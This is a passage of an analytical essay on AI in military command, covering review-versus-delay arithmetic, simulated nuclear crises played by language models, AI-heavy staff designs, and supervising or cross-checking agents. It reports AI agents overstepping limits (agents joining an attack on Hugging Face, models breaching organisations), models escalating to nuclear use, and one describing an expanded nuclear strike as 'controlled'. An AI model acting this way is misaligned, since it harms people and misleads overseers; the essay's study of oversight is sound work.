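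Annett (2026) proposes a more moderate version in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*. She also thinks faster decisions will prove decisive, but she would tighten or loosen human control as tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation change. This suits a headquarters that handles both fuel deliveries and air strikes. However, a faster tempo is a reason to loosen control, while a higher risk of escalation is a reason to tighten it. The two tend to rise together in a crisis, and Annett gives no rule for deciding which should take priority.

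### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI makes people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, so it includes labelling a shape under netting as well as forecasting the enemy's next move. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Their shorter article in The National Interest, *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, uses the example of an umbrella. A program can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying one.

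Suppose software predicts for the colonel that crossing at the ford will result in 40 casualties and take six hours, while crossing the road bridge will result in 90 and take two. Even perfect forecasts would not settle whether saving four hours is worth 50 more casualties. That depends on what the division needs the road for and what she is willing to ask of her soldiers.

When one good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever goes with it, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, argue that AI makes prediction cheap, so armed forces will need more good data and more judgment. How much they can automate depends on both, and the paper distinguishes four cases.

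| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear aims** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult aims** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Tasks with clear aims but poor data are the most deceptive, because a clear aim makes a task look ready for automation. Everyone who handled the Minab target presumably agreed that schools were off limits, but the record of what stood there was wrong.

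Clear aims also let a commander make one judgment in advance and apply it many times, as the colonel did when she allowed guns to fire on launchers more than 500 metres from a building. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect such rules to concentrate decisions at the top. Where nobody can write one, each prediction needs its own judgment, and often a junior officer has to make it.

In a 2018 theoretical paper, summarised in The Living Library's *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Goldfarb, Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans found that better prediction makes judgment more valuable only as long as judgment is not too difficult. In complex situations, the effect on the value of judgment depends largely on whether better prediction makes it possible to automate the decision. Lacey thinks it will, while Goldfarb and Lindsay treat automation as an exception for a few well-defined tasks.

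A larger difficulty is that armed forces may exercise less judgment even if they need more of it. In Gaza, one officer spent about 20 seconds on each name. Before the war with Iran, the Pentagon cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Goldfarb and Lindsay are more convincing about what armies need than about what armies will do. They also expected AI to bring delay and confusion rather than faster and more decisive operations. American strikes on Iran were fast, but their speed doesn't show that they were decisive.

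### Whether software can understand a war

Some scholars doubt that machines could command even with much better data. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue that command requires abduction, reasoning from a puzzling observation to its best explanation. Machine learning is inductive, drawing general patterns from many examples, and they argue that no amount of data or computing power turns induction into abduction.

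For example, the colonel's drone footage shows trucks leaving the far bank at dusk with their headlights on. Past cases suggest a withdrawal. But withdrawing soldiers normally hide their lights, so she asks what would explain the headlights and concludes that the enemy wants her to see them.

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), by James Johnson, reaches a similar conclusion using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), the American strategist John Boyd's description of how people make decisions in conflict. Johnson emphasises orientation, the experience, culture and earlier beliefs through which a commander interprets what she sees. Officers often treat the loop as a race to finish first, but if an army's orientation is poor, speeding up only leads it to the wrong action sooner. He argues that AI cannot effectively or reliably even complement people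 in understanding the strategic environment.

Results from 2025 and 2026 have weakened parts of this case. In the Air Force's experiments, software planned well on problems that were new to it, and crews could use its plans. Because those were small tactical problems, the results are weaker evidence against Johnson's claim about strategy than against a general claim that AI can't help commanders. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, bears more directly on strategy. It quotes language model output that has at least the form of abduction. The output identifies a mismatch between an opponent's signals and actions, compares deception and poor impulse control as explanations, and concludes that deception is the better one.

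Hunter and Bowen could answer that the model was imitating abductive reasoning from its training text. The distinction matters to a commander if the imitation fails in unfamiliar situations, where she most needs help. But much staff work doesn't depend on abduction. Gallitelli notes that military intelligence already relies on both deduction, such as working from an enemy's doctrine, and induction from its recent operations.

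Lindsay's 2023 article takes eight conditions that favour machine learning, drawn up by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and finds that war meets few of them. Some of these objections are now weaker. One condition is that a task doesn't require long chains of reasoning based on background knowledge, but language models now handle many tasks that do. Another is that a large set of worked examples is available, but the programs in the third Air Force experiment planned from a briefing of about 20 pages. A third is that nobody needs a detailed explanation. Language models can now supply one, although it may not give the real reason for the recommendation.

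Other conditions are as hard to meet as before. Machine learning works best when feedback is clear and the pattern it has learned changes slowly. In war, feedback is late and ambiguous, and the enemy changes its behaviour on purpose. Lindsay points out that when AI speeds up war, it also speeds up the changes that make its predictions unreliable.

Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasts but not to eliminate surprise, because the necessary data is often missing, corrupted or faked. People have the same difficulty. As Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge, nearly everyone overestimated Russia and underestimated Ukraine in 2022.

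Questions of value will remain even if the software improves. In a summary of his article for CSIS, a Washington research centre, Johnson asks which interests a state should sacrifice its soldiers for, and when it should seek peace rather than escalate. A model can forecast the consequences of each answer and even recommend one, but the choice depends on what the country wants, which its leaders can't learn from a better forecast.

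### Machines that direct people

In 2023, Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke used the phrase "minotaurs, not centaurs" to describe a different future, in which machines direct people rather than people directing machines. A minotaur has a bull's head on a human body, while a centaur has a human head on a horse's body.

Ride-hailing is already a mild civilian example of software directing people. Lindsay describes how the companies automate routes and billing but still rely on drivers to keep passengers safe and get through crowded streets. The software assigns people the physical work that is hard to automate. A gun battery could end up in much the same position. Maven proposes which unit should strike which target, and if officers accept nearly every proposal, the software in effect directs the crews, even though each order is issued in the colonel's name.

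Goldfarb and Lindsay would reply that command also means motivating soldiers and giving them a common purpose, which AI cannot do. That is probably true of a company crossing a river under fire, but the need to motivate soldiers is less of an obstacle to using AI when a crew sits 20 kilometres away and receives coordinates on a screen.

The Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* raises the possibility that if commanders at every level rely on AI, the army will centralise its decisions in an imperfect model without anyone at the top ordering it. Mission command depends on captains trying different things when their routes are blocked, but if they all consult the same program, they may all get the same bad idea.

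### When review is worth the delay

Much of the dispute between Lacey and his critics is about quantities, and a rough calculation helps to separate the cases. Review pays when

error rate × detection rate × harm of acting on an error > cost of delay.

Suppose 3% of recommendations are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones, and acting on a wrong one does 100 units of harm. Review then prevents 0.03 × 0.60 × 100 = 1.8 units of harm per recommendation on average. It is worthwhile if the delay does 0.5 units of harm per recommendation, but not if it does 5.

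A headquarters can also use the calculation to decide how long to spend on a review. With the invented detection rates from the earlier example, a quick look that catches 30% of errors saves 0.9 units, and a 15-minute review that catches 80% saves 2.4. The extra ten minutes are worthwhile if spending them loses less than 1.5 units.

Better software makes review less valuable. If the error rate fell from 3% to 0.3%, review would prevent only 0.18 units of harm, which would no longer justify even the less harmful delay. But if a mistake would do 10,000 units of harm, the same review would still prevent 18. As software improves, commanders can reasonably stop reviewing minor decisions long before they stop reviewing the gravest ones.

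The AI's error rate is hardest to measure when it matters most. Nobody knows the rate on the first day against a new enemy, and a single fault, such as the missing rule about cloud, can suddenly raise it. So some random checks are worth keeping even where routine review isn't worthwhile.

The formula also leaves out the loss from wrongly rejecting good recommendations. If reviewers reject 2% of them and each rejection loses 20 units, the loss is about 0.4, and review still has a net benefit of 1.4. If they reject 10%, the loss is about 1.9, and review does slightly more harm than good, even without counting the delay.

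Some harms can't be compared on a single scale. The War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical enemy commander, responsible for scores of coalition deaths, who is in a compound near a site of great cultural importance. Analysts have identified him correctly, and the expected harm to civilians is within legal limits. But he is also talking to a faction that is exploring a ceasefire through a back channel that took months to set up, and killing him would almost certainly end the talks. He is now preparing to leave the compound, and nobody knows where he is going.

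This recommendation contains no error by the usual standard, so the formula gives review a value of zero. One could call the strike an error because it defeats the purpose of the war, but a reviewer could detect that only if she knew about the talks, and diplomats may have told very few people. Even with full information, someone would have to weigh the lives the target may take next month against the chance of a ceasefire, and putting a number on that comparison would require making the choice first.

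As a practical safeguard, a higher headquarters could keep a list of people whose deaths would have political consequences and reserve the decision to strike them for itself. It would not have to explain why a name was on the list. The list would still miss anyone whose importance nobody had recognised. Johnson warns more generally that confining AI to tactical decisions won't contain its effects, because tactical actions can have strategic consequences.

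### Five kinds of decision

| Decision | Cost of waiting | Harm of a mistake | Reasonable division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Very high within seconds | Low in empty airspace, very high near airliners | Software fires within limits, and people decide when to switch it on |
| Cyber defence | Often high within minutes | Usually small and reversible on one's own network | Software isolates machines, and people approve action on other networks |
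| Planned strike on a building | Usually low | High and permanent | Software gathers and compares evidence, and people review every target |
| Campaign plan | Moderate | High, and visible only later | The commander sets the aims, software drafts and checks, and she decides |
| Going to war | Usually low, unless an attack has begun | Potentially unlimited | Political leaders decide, and AI at most supplies information |

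In **missile defence**, waiting for a crew's approval might do an average of 50 units of harm, because some missiles get through. In empty wartime airspace, with the earlier figures, review prevents 1.8 units of harm, so the crew should let the system fire. Under an airline route, the error rate might be 5% and the harm from each error 2,000 units. Review would then prevent 60 units of harm and be worth the delay, provided that the crew could catch 60% of errors in a few seconds. If the crew caught only 20%, review would prevent 20 units, and automatic fire would do less harm than review. But automatic fire would still do an average of 100 units of harm per engagement, so the commander would do better to close the air route or move the battery.

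An air defence commander's main decision is when to allow automatic fire, and she can often make it hours ahead. War on the Rocks treats automated air defence as the closest precedent for AI that completes a decision, but only within a narrow range of situations that people defined beforehand. A program that nominates people or buildings as targets across a whole country has no comparable limits.

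**Cyber defence** suits automation well because wrongly disconnecting a clerk's laptop wastes an hour of the clerk's time, while waiting for approval may let a wiper (a program that erases data) spread through the headquarters. Goldfarb and Lindsay think Microsoft's defence of Ukraine against Russian wipers probably relied on AI to detect them. But a commander should exempt some of her own machines from automatic disconnection, such as the computer that controls a gun battery during a fight. She should also decide separately whether to strike back, because attackers often work through other people's computers and a mistaken counterattack could disable a hospital in a neutral country.

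Human review of **planned strikes** is worthwhile even when the AI's error rate is low. If one target in 500 were wrong, reviewers caught 60% of these errors, and each uncaught error did 1,000 units of harm, review would prevent an average of 1.2 units of harm per target. Waiting another day to hit an old warehouse does almost no harm. The main objection is that delay could lose the advantage of surprise, since an enemy may empty the warehouse after the first attack, but staff can finish their review before the commander sets the date. A launcher, by contrast, may drive off within the hour, so a headquarters should sort its targets by the harm waiting would do as well as by the software's confidence score.

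For **campaign plans**, nobody can supply the error rate or the detection rate. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* contrasts software that identifies enemy vehicles with language models that help plan operations. Operators can, at least in principle, check whether the software identified a vehicle correctly, and retrain it if it didn't. With a language model's plan, as with any plan, a staff can't verify in advance how the enemy will react. But if software writes a draft in one minute instead of 19, a colonel can spend the 18 minutes saved questioning it and take no longer than before.

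Even Lacey wants people to make the **decision to go to war**, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before. But he would let military systems defend themselves without human authorisation once an enemy attacks, so a machine would decide whether an attack had begun. If it was wrong and struck the supposed attacker, it would start a war. Political leaders could reduce that danger by allowing software to shoot down incoming missiles but not to fire back at another country's territory.

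AI can influence a decision to use nuclear weapons without making it. The Australian National University's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) lists displaced human judgment, unintended escalation and automation bias among its concerns. A president who keeps the final say may still rely on a model's summary of a crisis. Rules on who may order the use of nuclear weapons don't solve this problem, so it matters what advice the models tend to give.

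### Language models in simulated crises

Payne had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew about the change.

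At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons for battlefield use) in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice. Payne attributes both cases in his main text to accidents that worsened already extreme choices, but in some footnotes he describes all-out war as the model's own decision.

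Eight of the options involved giving something up, starting with a minimal concession. No model chose any of them, even when losing. The mildest action the models took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had often announced stronger action than it took, so Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which it described as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". An officer who read only that description could mistake the plan for a cautious one.

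The games also help test the claims about prediction. Models often forecast their opponents' moves accurately in open-ended games, but their forecasts were badly wrong when a deadline changed an opponent's behaviour. Gemini's output raised the possibility that repeated false alarms could hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

These results don't show what a model would advise in a real crisis. There were only 21 games, and Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. The models played leaders in a contest with a winner, so they had less reason to concede than a government with cities to protect. No people played the same games for comparison.

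Payne reports that an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses also changed easily with how the researchers described the situation. Rivera and colleagues (2024) also found that several models tended to escalate. Both studies used older models, but their results are broadly consistent with Payne's. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to proliferation and arms control.

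A staff that wants to use a language model in a crisis can test it for these tendencies first. The staff could run the same scenario with and without a deadline and compare the recommendations. It could also require the model to include at least one concession in every set of options, since the models in Payne's games never chose one on their own.

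## How would headquarters and chains of command change?

Testing a model in these ways takes staff time, but most proposals for AI in headquarters would leave a commander with fewer people. Armies still divide their staffs much as Napoleon's did, into sections such as personnel, intelligence, operations and supply. Each new specialty, such as cyber, has to coordinate with all the others. The Conversation's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) calls this the "Napoleonic staff trap", in which armed forces add more people to solve ever harder problems. US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) argues that AI both speeds up such a staff and moves much of the thinking from people to machines. A headquarters then has to decide which people it still needs.

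### Three designs for a smaller staff

*Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a study for the research centre CSIS, proposes three staffs built around AI agents. Each is based on a sociologist's theory of how people and organisations form networks, but the colonel's river crossing shows the differences more clearly.

The **Networked Staff** keeps the familiar sections but makes them much smaller and gives each one an agent. A few intelligence officers would work with their agent to estimate what the enemy might do. That agent would pass the estimate to the artillery section's agent, which would suggest targets and check them against the available ammunition. Officers would review the agents' conclusions before the colonel sees them. The colonel keeps an expert in every field, but the reviews slow the work down, and the plan can fail if the links between agents break.

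The **Relational Staff** replaces the sections with several teams of agents. Each team covers every staff function and can run a whole planning cycle within seconds. A human "switcher", probably the colonel herself, gives the teams different tasks and compares the results. She might tell one team to plan the ford and another to plan the rush on the road bridge, then have each critique the other's plan. This design needs the fewest people and depends most on their quality. A colonel without enough experience will ask the wrong questions. Jensen and Strohmeyer also expect an enemy to target the few trained switchers, possibly with blackmail or assassination.

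The **Adaptive Staff** is organised around planning, execution and assessment instead of staff sections. A small group of officers works with a planning agent that draws on doctrine and military history. Other agents compare its plan with the state of the units, their supplies and the enemy's likely routes, and send back corrections. If the fuel trucks are late, the agents revise the plan for the crossing without being asked, but the colonel's battalions have to rehearse one version. Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that constant revision could undermine unity of effort, and that agents waiting for the next update could slow the staff down.

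The three designs would also give the colonel different roles. In the Relational Staff, she can still direct the work because she tells each team what kind of plan to prepare. In the Adaptive Staff, she could come close to supervising by exception if revised orders reach the battalions without her approval. Jensen and Strohmeyer want people to keep making the decisions, but they don't specify which revisions she would have to approve.

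### How CSIS compared the designs

The researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini more than 200 texts on the sociologists' theories, the history of staffs, and American and Chinese doctrine. The models helped work out the three designs and list their strengths and weaknesses. The models then scored each design against three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a massive missile and air strike, and a landing. In three workshops, groups of about ten officers discussed what the models had written. The models gave each design 90 scores, which averaged as follows:

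| Staff | Blockade | Strike | Landing | Published overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |

The study's main finding is that the Adaptive Staff came first in every scenario, but its appendix ranks the Relational Staff first in the landing. The Adaptive Staff's three scores average 4.23, not the published 4.39. A landing score of 4.70 would give the published average and put the Adaptive Staff first in every scenario, but it would contradict the appendix's discussion of the landing. The Adaptive Staff has the highest average with either score.

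A bigger problem is that the scores are three language models' predictions, not results from staffs that planned anything. The models based these predictions on descriptions, some of which they had helped to write. The differences between designs are statistically significant, but that shows only that the models' predictions were fairly consistent when repeated. The models did not score a conventional staff, so the scores can't support the study's claim that smaller staffs produced more viable options faster than larger ones.

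CSIS's page for Jensen and Strohmeyer's study, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, lists one direct sponsor, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also runs Agent Network. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose Donovan software the researchers used. Both the office and Scale AI have an interest in finding that headquarters need AI agents. The study calls its results illustrative, and its scores don't show whether they do. Better evidence would come from its main recommendation, a campaign of experiments lasting several years in which rival staffs face the same scenarios and Congress receives annual reports.

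### Whom to cut and whom to keep

Wargames at the U.S. Army War College offer a little evidence on how officers behave with such software. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 game in which one team used Donovan with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but needed resources the force didn't have. The players realised this half an hour into the game, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost because of the delay.

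In another exercise that month, students wrote an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither their work nor the software's output mentioned Taiwan. The lead instructor noticed the omission because he had seen Taiwan disappear from students' proposals once it was less in the news.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that AI agents don't yet justify reorganising staffs, though they call their evidence anecdotal. A current model might well have checked the resources, but the first game is mainly about how the players reacted, and a better model wouldn't necessarily change that. The Taiwan case is less convincing because they don't report that anyone asked the software what the students had overlooked. In both exercises, a headquarters would have benefited from an experienced officer who had no part in the conversation with the machine.

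An October 2026 article in War on the Rocks proposes building the smaller staff around such officers, cutting most deeply among the people who produce information and least among those with the expertise to challenge it. Software would collect reports, assemble briefings and update the running estimates, while officers questioned the results. A smaller headquarters would also need less equipment and send out fewer radio signals, so it could hide and move more easily. The article recommends trying this in one headquarters first.

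Suppose the colonel's intelligence section has eight people who gather and sort reports and four who test the conclusions, and the Army wants to halve it. If the Army cuts both groups evenly, two testers remain, one for each of two shifts, with nobody to replace either of them if she is wounded. If it instead cuts six of the people who gather and sort reports, all four testers stay. The section still shrinks to six people, but it has twice as many to question the software.

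In practice the two jobs overlap. An analyst who sorted the drone footage knows that the report of a launcher is based on one blurred frame, but an officer who reads only the finished estimate doesn't. The article recognises that reviewing a polished recommendation is a different task from building one. A section could reduce the problem by having its challengers prepare a few estimates by hand each week, which would also help them keep their planning skills.

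Armed forces may also make the mistake of cutting staff who challenge recommendations, because these staff may go weeks without finding a serious error, while those who produce information have something to show for every shift. The Pentagon cut Central Command's civilian-harm team before the war with Iran, which is the opposite of what the article recommends.

### How many agents one officer can supervise

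A smaller staff also depends on each remaining officer being able to supervise several agents at once. Engineers who study how many robots one operator can control use a measure called fan-out:

agents per supervisor = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an agent can work acceptably by itself. Interaction time is how long the supervisor then needs to check its work and give it new instructions. If each agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, a supervisor can deal with five others while one works, so she can handle six in total.

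A supervisor can handle fewer agents if each one has to wait while the supervisor finishes with another or works out what this one has been doing. If each round includes four minutes of waiting, the formula adds them to the interaction time. The result is 20 ÷ 8 + 1, or 3.5, which means three agents in practice.

Even if no agent ever has to wait, one supervisor can handle at most six agents. Six agents that each need four minutes fill the whole 24-minute round, so she has no time to look at the map or talk to the colonel. In a battle, the agents' requests also don't arrive one at a time. If the enemy attacks and all six need her at once, the last one waits 20 minutes.

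A headquarters can raise the number of agents per officer by supervising them badly. If the officer spends one minute on each agent instead of four, the formula gives 21 agents. It also gives 21 if she keeps the four-minute checks but leaves the agents alone for 80 minutes between them. Neither change makes the agents more reliable, but both would look more efficient in a report to the Pentagon.

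The formula treats interaction time as fixed, but it should grow with the amount of work to check. In 20 minutes, a human planner may produce half a page and an agent may produce 30 plans. A more useful test would be to give the same officers two, four and eight agents, plant errors in the agents' work, and count how many the officers catch. The headquarters would stop adding agents when the share of errors caught fell below what the task requires.

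### Whether AI moves decisions up or down

The same software could let a general supervise far more of the battle himself. The colonel's division commander could see the launcher by the barn on his own screen and assign a gun to it without telling her. The software could also give a captain at the ford planning help that used to require a brigade staff. Whether control moves up or down the chain of command depends on what else limits a headquarters and on what senior officers want.

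In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article for the US Army War College, Matei and Reed (2025) argue that AI can support mission command by keeping information deliberately unequal, with units in the field sending a great deal of detail upwards and receiving only a little in return. The software first turns raw material such as drone footage into linked records of places, units and events, which they call condensation. It then selects what each user needs, which they call distillation. A captain might receive one alert about tanks three kilometres north instead of forty video feeds. They cite research showing that extra information improves decisions only up to a point, after which it makes them worse.

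They also warn that a general with a complete view may hover over every tactical decision. A less visible danger is that whoever sets the software's filter influences a captain without giving him an order, because he can't consider a road that the software has left off his screen. In the story that opens their article, a Ukrainian captain requests a strike on a suspected armoured column without needing the full feeds. If the filter had been wrong, he would have had little to check it against. Captains should therefore be able to open the underlying data, even if they rarely have time.

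*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), from the RAND Corporation, recommends that the U.S. military look for ways to use AI to support mission command. According to ScienceBlog's summary of the reasoning, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, armies delegate mainly because headquarters and forward units know different things, and only secondarily because generals can't think fast enough. For example, a captain might know that the far bank is too muddy for trucks, while the division knows that the second brigade is six hours late. AI makes both levels more capable without removing that difference.

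More sensors would narrow the gap between what generals and front-line troops know, since a drone can show a general the conditions on the ground. But Burdette and his colleagues also expect armies to use AI for deception, with decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites, so a fuller picture may still be wrong. If an enemy jammed the network at a critical moment, a general who had directed every company on quiet days would lose that view and have to rely on captains who were used to waiting for instructions.

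RAND's argument is more convincing about which arrangement works best than about which one armies will adopt. A general who can intervene may do so even when the captain knows better. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process And Mission Command* also warns of micromanagement, and suggests treating centralisation and decentralisation as two ends of a scale, with a different setting for each mission. The division in the example already does this by reserving decisions on strikes with high expected harm to civilians while letting the colonel choose her crossing site. If such limits are written down before a battle, the general has fewer excuses to interfere during it.

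China's leaders have stronger reasons to keep control at the top. According to RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future* (2026), some Chinese military researchers want mission command, but Beijing prefers centralised political control. If centralised command continues, RAND expects slower, less flexible and lower-quality decisions. RAND adds that the dual structure of Party and military command would remain a weakness even if China adopted mission command.

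AI might seem to let Beijing improve military decisions without trusting its officers more. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of Chinese military requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 for technology in areas such as command, intelligence and targeting. War on the Rocks reports that Chinese procurement documents describe decision-support systems partly as a remedy for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. The Chinese military's newspaper promises that final authority will stay with human commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks that promise may no longer be possible to keep.

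Software would probably improve a weak officer's average decision. But weak officers are the least able to notice when the software fails, so an enemy could do great damage by deceiving the software alone. It's uncertain how far Chinese commanders will delegate. Breaking Defense (2024) quoted RAND's Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga as saying that some Chinese writers wanted AI to empower frontline commanders, but that outsiders could hardly tell whether China's leaders were listening.

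### Commanding agents as subordinates

In a separate article for War on the Rocks, an American officer proposes extending mission command, an arrangement between people, to AI agents. He has led cyber missions and, as a hobby, runs dozens of agents that look for underpriced computer hardware. He wants the armed forces to command agents rather than "use" them, with people keeping all the authority and all the risk. Commanders would first qualify agents on real tasks, then give them a commander's intent. They would run the models on computers that the unit controls and test whether the agents keep to the intent when communications fail.

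The suggestion about qualifications is useful whatever one calls the agents. In tests by METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, but failed twice on a task that takes a person ten seconds. A colonel can assume that a captain who plans river crossings can also read a map, but she can't make that kind of assumption about an agent, so she needs a record of how it performs on each task.

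Keeping the model on the unit's own computers would also prevent its maker from changing it overnight, which is one objection to relying on software. The unit could qualify one version and keep using it until it had tested the next. However, models small enough for a field headquarters may be less capable, although he argues that the largest model is not always the best for a mission.

His argument that agents count as subordinates is less persuasive. His main reason is that, unlike tools, they can break rules. A commander wants subordinates who will depart from an order when it no longer serves its purpose, but she trusts them to do so because she has seen their judgement and they will answer for the result. An agent that breaks a rule may have found a better route to the objective or misread the order, and it won't answer for the result in either case. He accepts that agents aren't answerable,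 so he wants commanders to own every risk.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) questions whether all the principles of mission command can apply to machines. Wilcox and Metcalf think mission command can't be automated at all, because it depends on commanders who know and care about their units. In their view, officers should stop using AI whenever they no longer understand the plan themselves, since they will have to brief it and answer for the consequences.

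The officer's article compares AI agents to the Army's mine-detecting dogs, which the Army classes as tools even though it gives dog teams missions and tracks their readiness. As a compromise, the Army could organise and certify agents in the same way without treating them as officers who have earned discretion.

In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, in which nearly a dozen people under a colonel develop AI agents for a few jobs on the Army's networks. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the task force has since planned a whole cyber protection team made up of agents. The agents train in an isolated test environment before they work on the Army's network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that the command treats each agent "just like a human operator", starting with tight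 limits and loosening them as the agent learns.

Every team of agents reports to a human team daily, and people check and retrain it where necessary, according to MeriTalk (2026). Eubank said that all work still has a human in the loop. The published accounts don't include how much of a day's work the human team examines, so it is unclear how thorough the daily check is. In a related programme, Project Griffin, the Army wants software that responds to intruders by itself within limits set by a human operator, which would be supervision by exception.

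Eubank also said that none of his agents had strayed so far, but other developers' agents have. METR found in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after an evaluation the month before. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency (July 2026).

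These agents worked for different organisations under different limits, so the cases don't show that the Army's agents will behave the same way. They are still a reason not to loosen several limits at once because an agent has a clean record. An agent that has behaved well while reading network logs has no track record in disconnecting computers. The command would have to qualify it again for the new task, as it would a clerk joining a gun crew.

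### Using one AI to check another

If officers can't examine everything the agents produce, a second AI can check the first. The Relational Staff does this when the colonel tells one of its rival teams to find faults in the other's plan. Maven's new function for re-examining the intelligence behind a target has a similar purpose.

If two programs each miss 30% of errors, the first would miss 15 of the 50 wrong recommendations in the earlier example. If the second program's mistakes are independent of the first's, it would miss 30% of those 15. Together, the programs would miss only 4.5 of the 50, or 9%.

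Now suppose that ten of the 50 errors come from an outdated database that both programs use, and that both programs miss all ten. Each program also misses five of the other 40 errors. Each still misses 15, so testing either program alone would give the same result as before. But the errors that both miss now include the ten from the database and, on average, less than one of the others, or just over 21% of the 50. A third program using the same database would also miss those ten.

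Programs can share faults even if different companies make them. They may have been trained on similar text, or given the same briefing or each other's conclusions. An enemy can also create a shared fault on purpose, since a good decoy may fool every program that analyses the same picture. In the CSIS study, three models from three companies favoured the Adaptive Staff overall, but all had been given the same 200 texts and prompts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent assessments would be.

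A headquarters can measure how often two programs miss the same errors by planting 100 known errors. If each program misses 30 and both miss the same nine, their errors look independent. If both miss the same 25, the second program catches only five that the first one missed. Giving the second program different data should help more than buying it from a different company. At Minab, a second program would have needed evidence from outside the military database to catch the error.

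More checks also mean more false alarms. If each program wrongly flags 5% of the 950 sound recommendations, independently of the other, together they flag about 93. At 15 minutes each, human reviewers would need more than 23 of their 80 hours to clear them. Catching most of the errors may justify that time, but the staff should account for it before stating how many reviewers the software has replaced.

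### Fewer people who can refuse

Automating a headquarters also reduces the number of people who could refuse an unlawful order. If a commander orders the shelling of a village today, the order passes through analysts, a legal adviser, an operations officer and a gun crew. Any of them can object to the order, delay it or report it, whereas an AI agent in the same position does what its settings allow.

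If each person who handles an unlawful order has a 5% chance of refusing, and they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 people will refuse. With five people, the chance falls to 23%. In practice, people influence one another and share a commander and a fear of punishment, so 20 people give less protection than this rough calculation suggests, although one refusal can also encourage others.

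Restraint can matter even when nobody has given an unlawful order. Jensen and Strohmeyer point to the Soviet submarine commanders who held back during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. They think human switchers could use similar discretion in the first days of a blockade, when the rules are unclear and a local clash could start a war. They still prefer the Adaptive Staff overall because of its speed.

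Defenders of automation can reply that soldiers often obey unlawful orders. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. A few refused to fire, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and some of the villagers, but most of the victims could not be saved. Machines don't kill out of fear or revenge, so replacing soldiers would remove some who commit such crimes as well as some who resist them. Automation is probably the better safeguard when soldiers start the killing themselves, but if a commander orders a massacre, human soldiers are probably safer because some may refuse.

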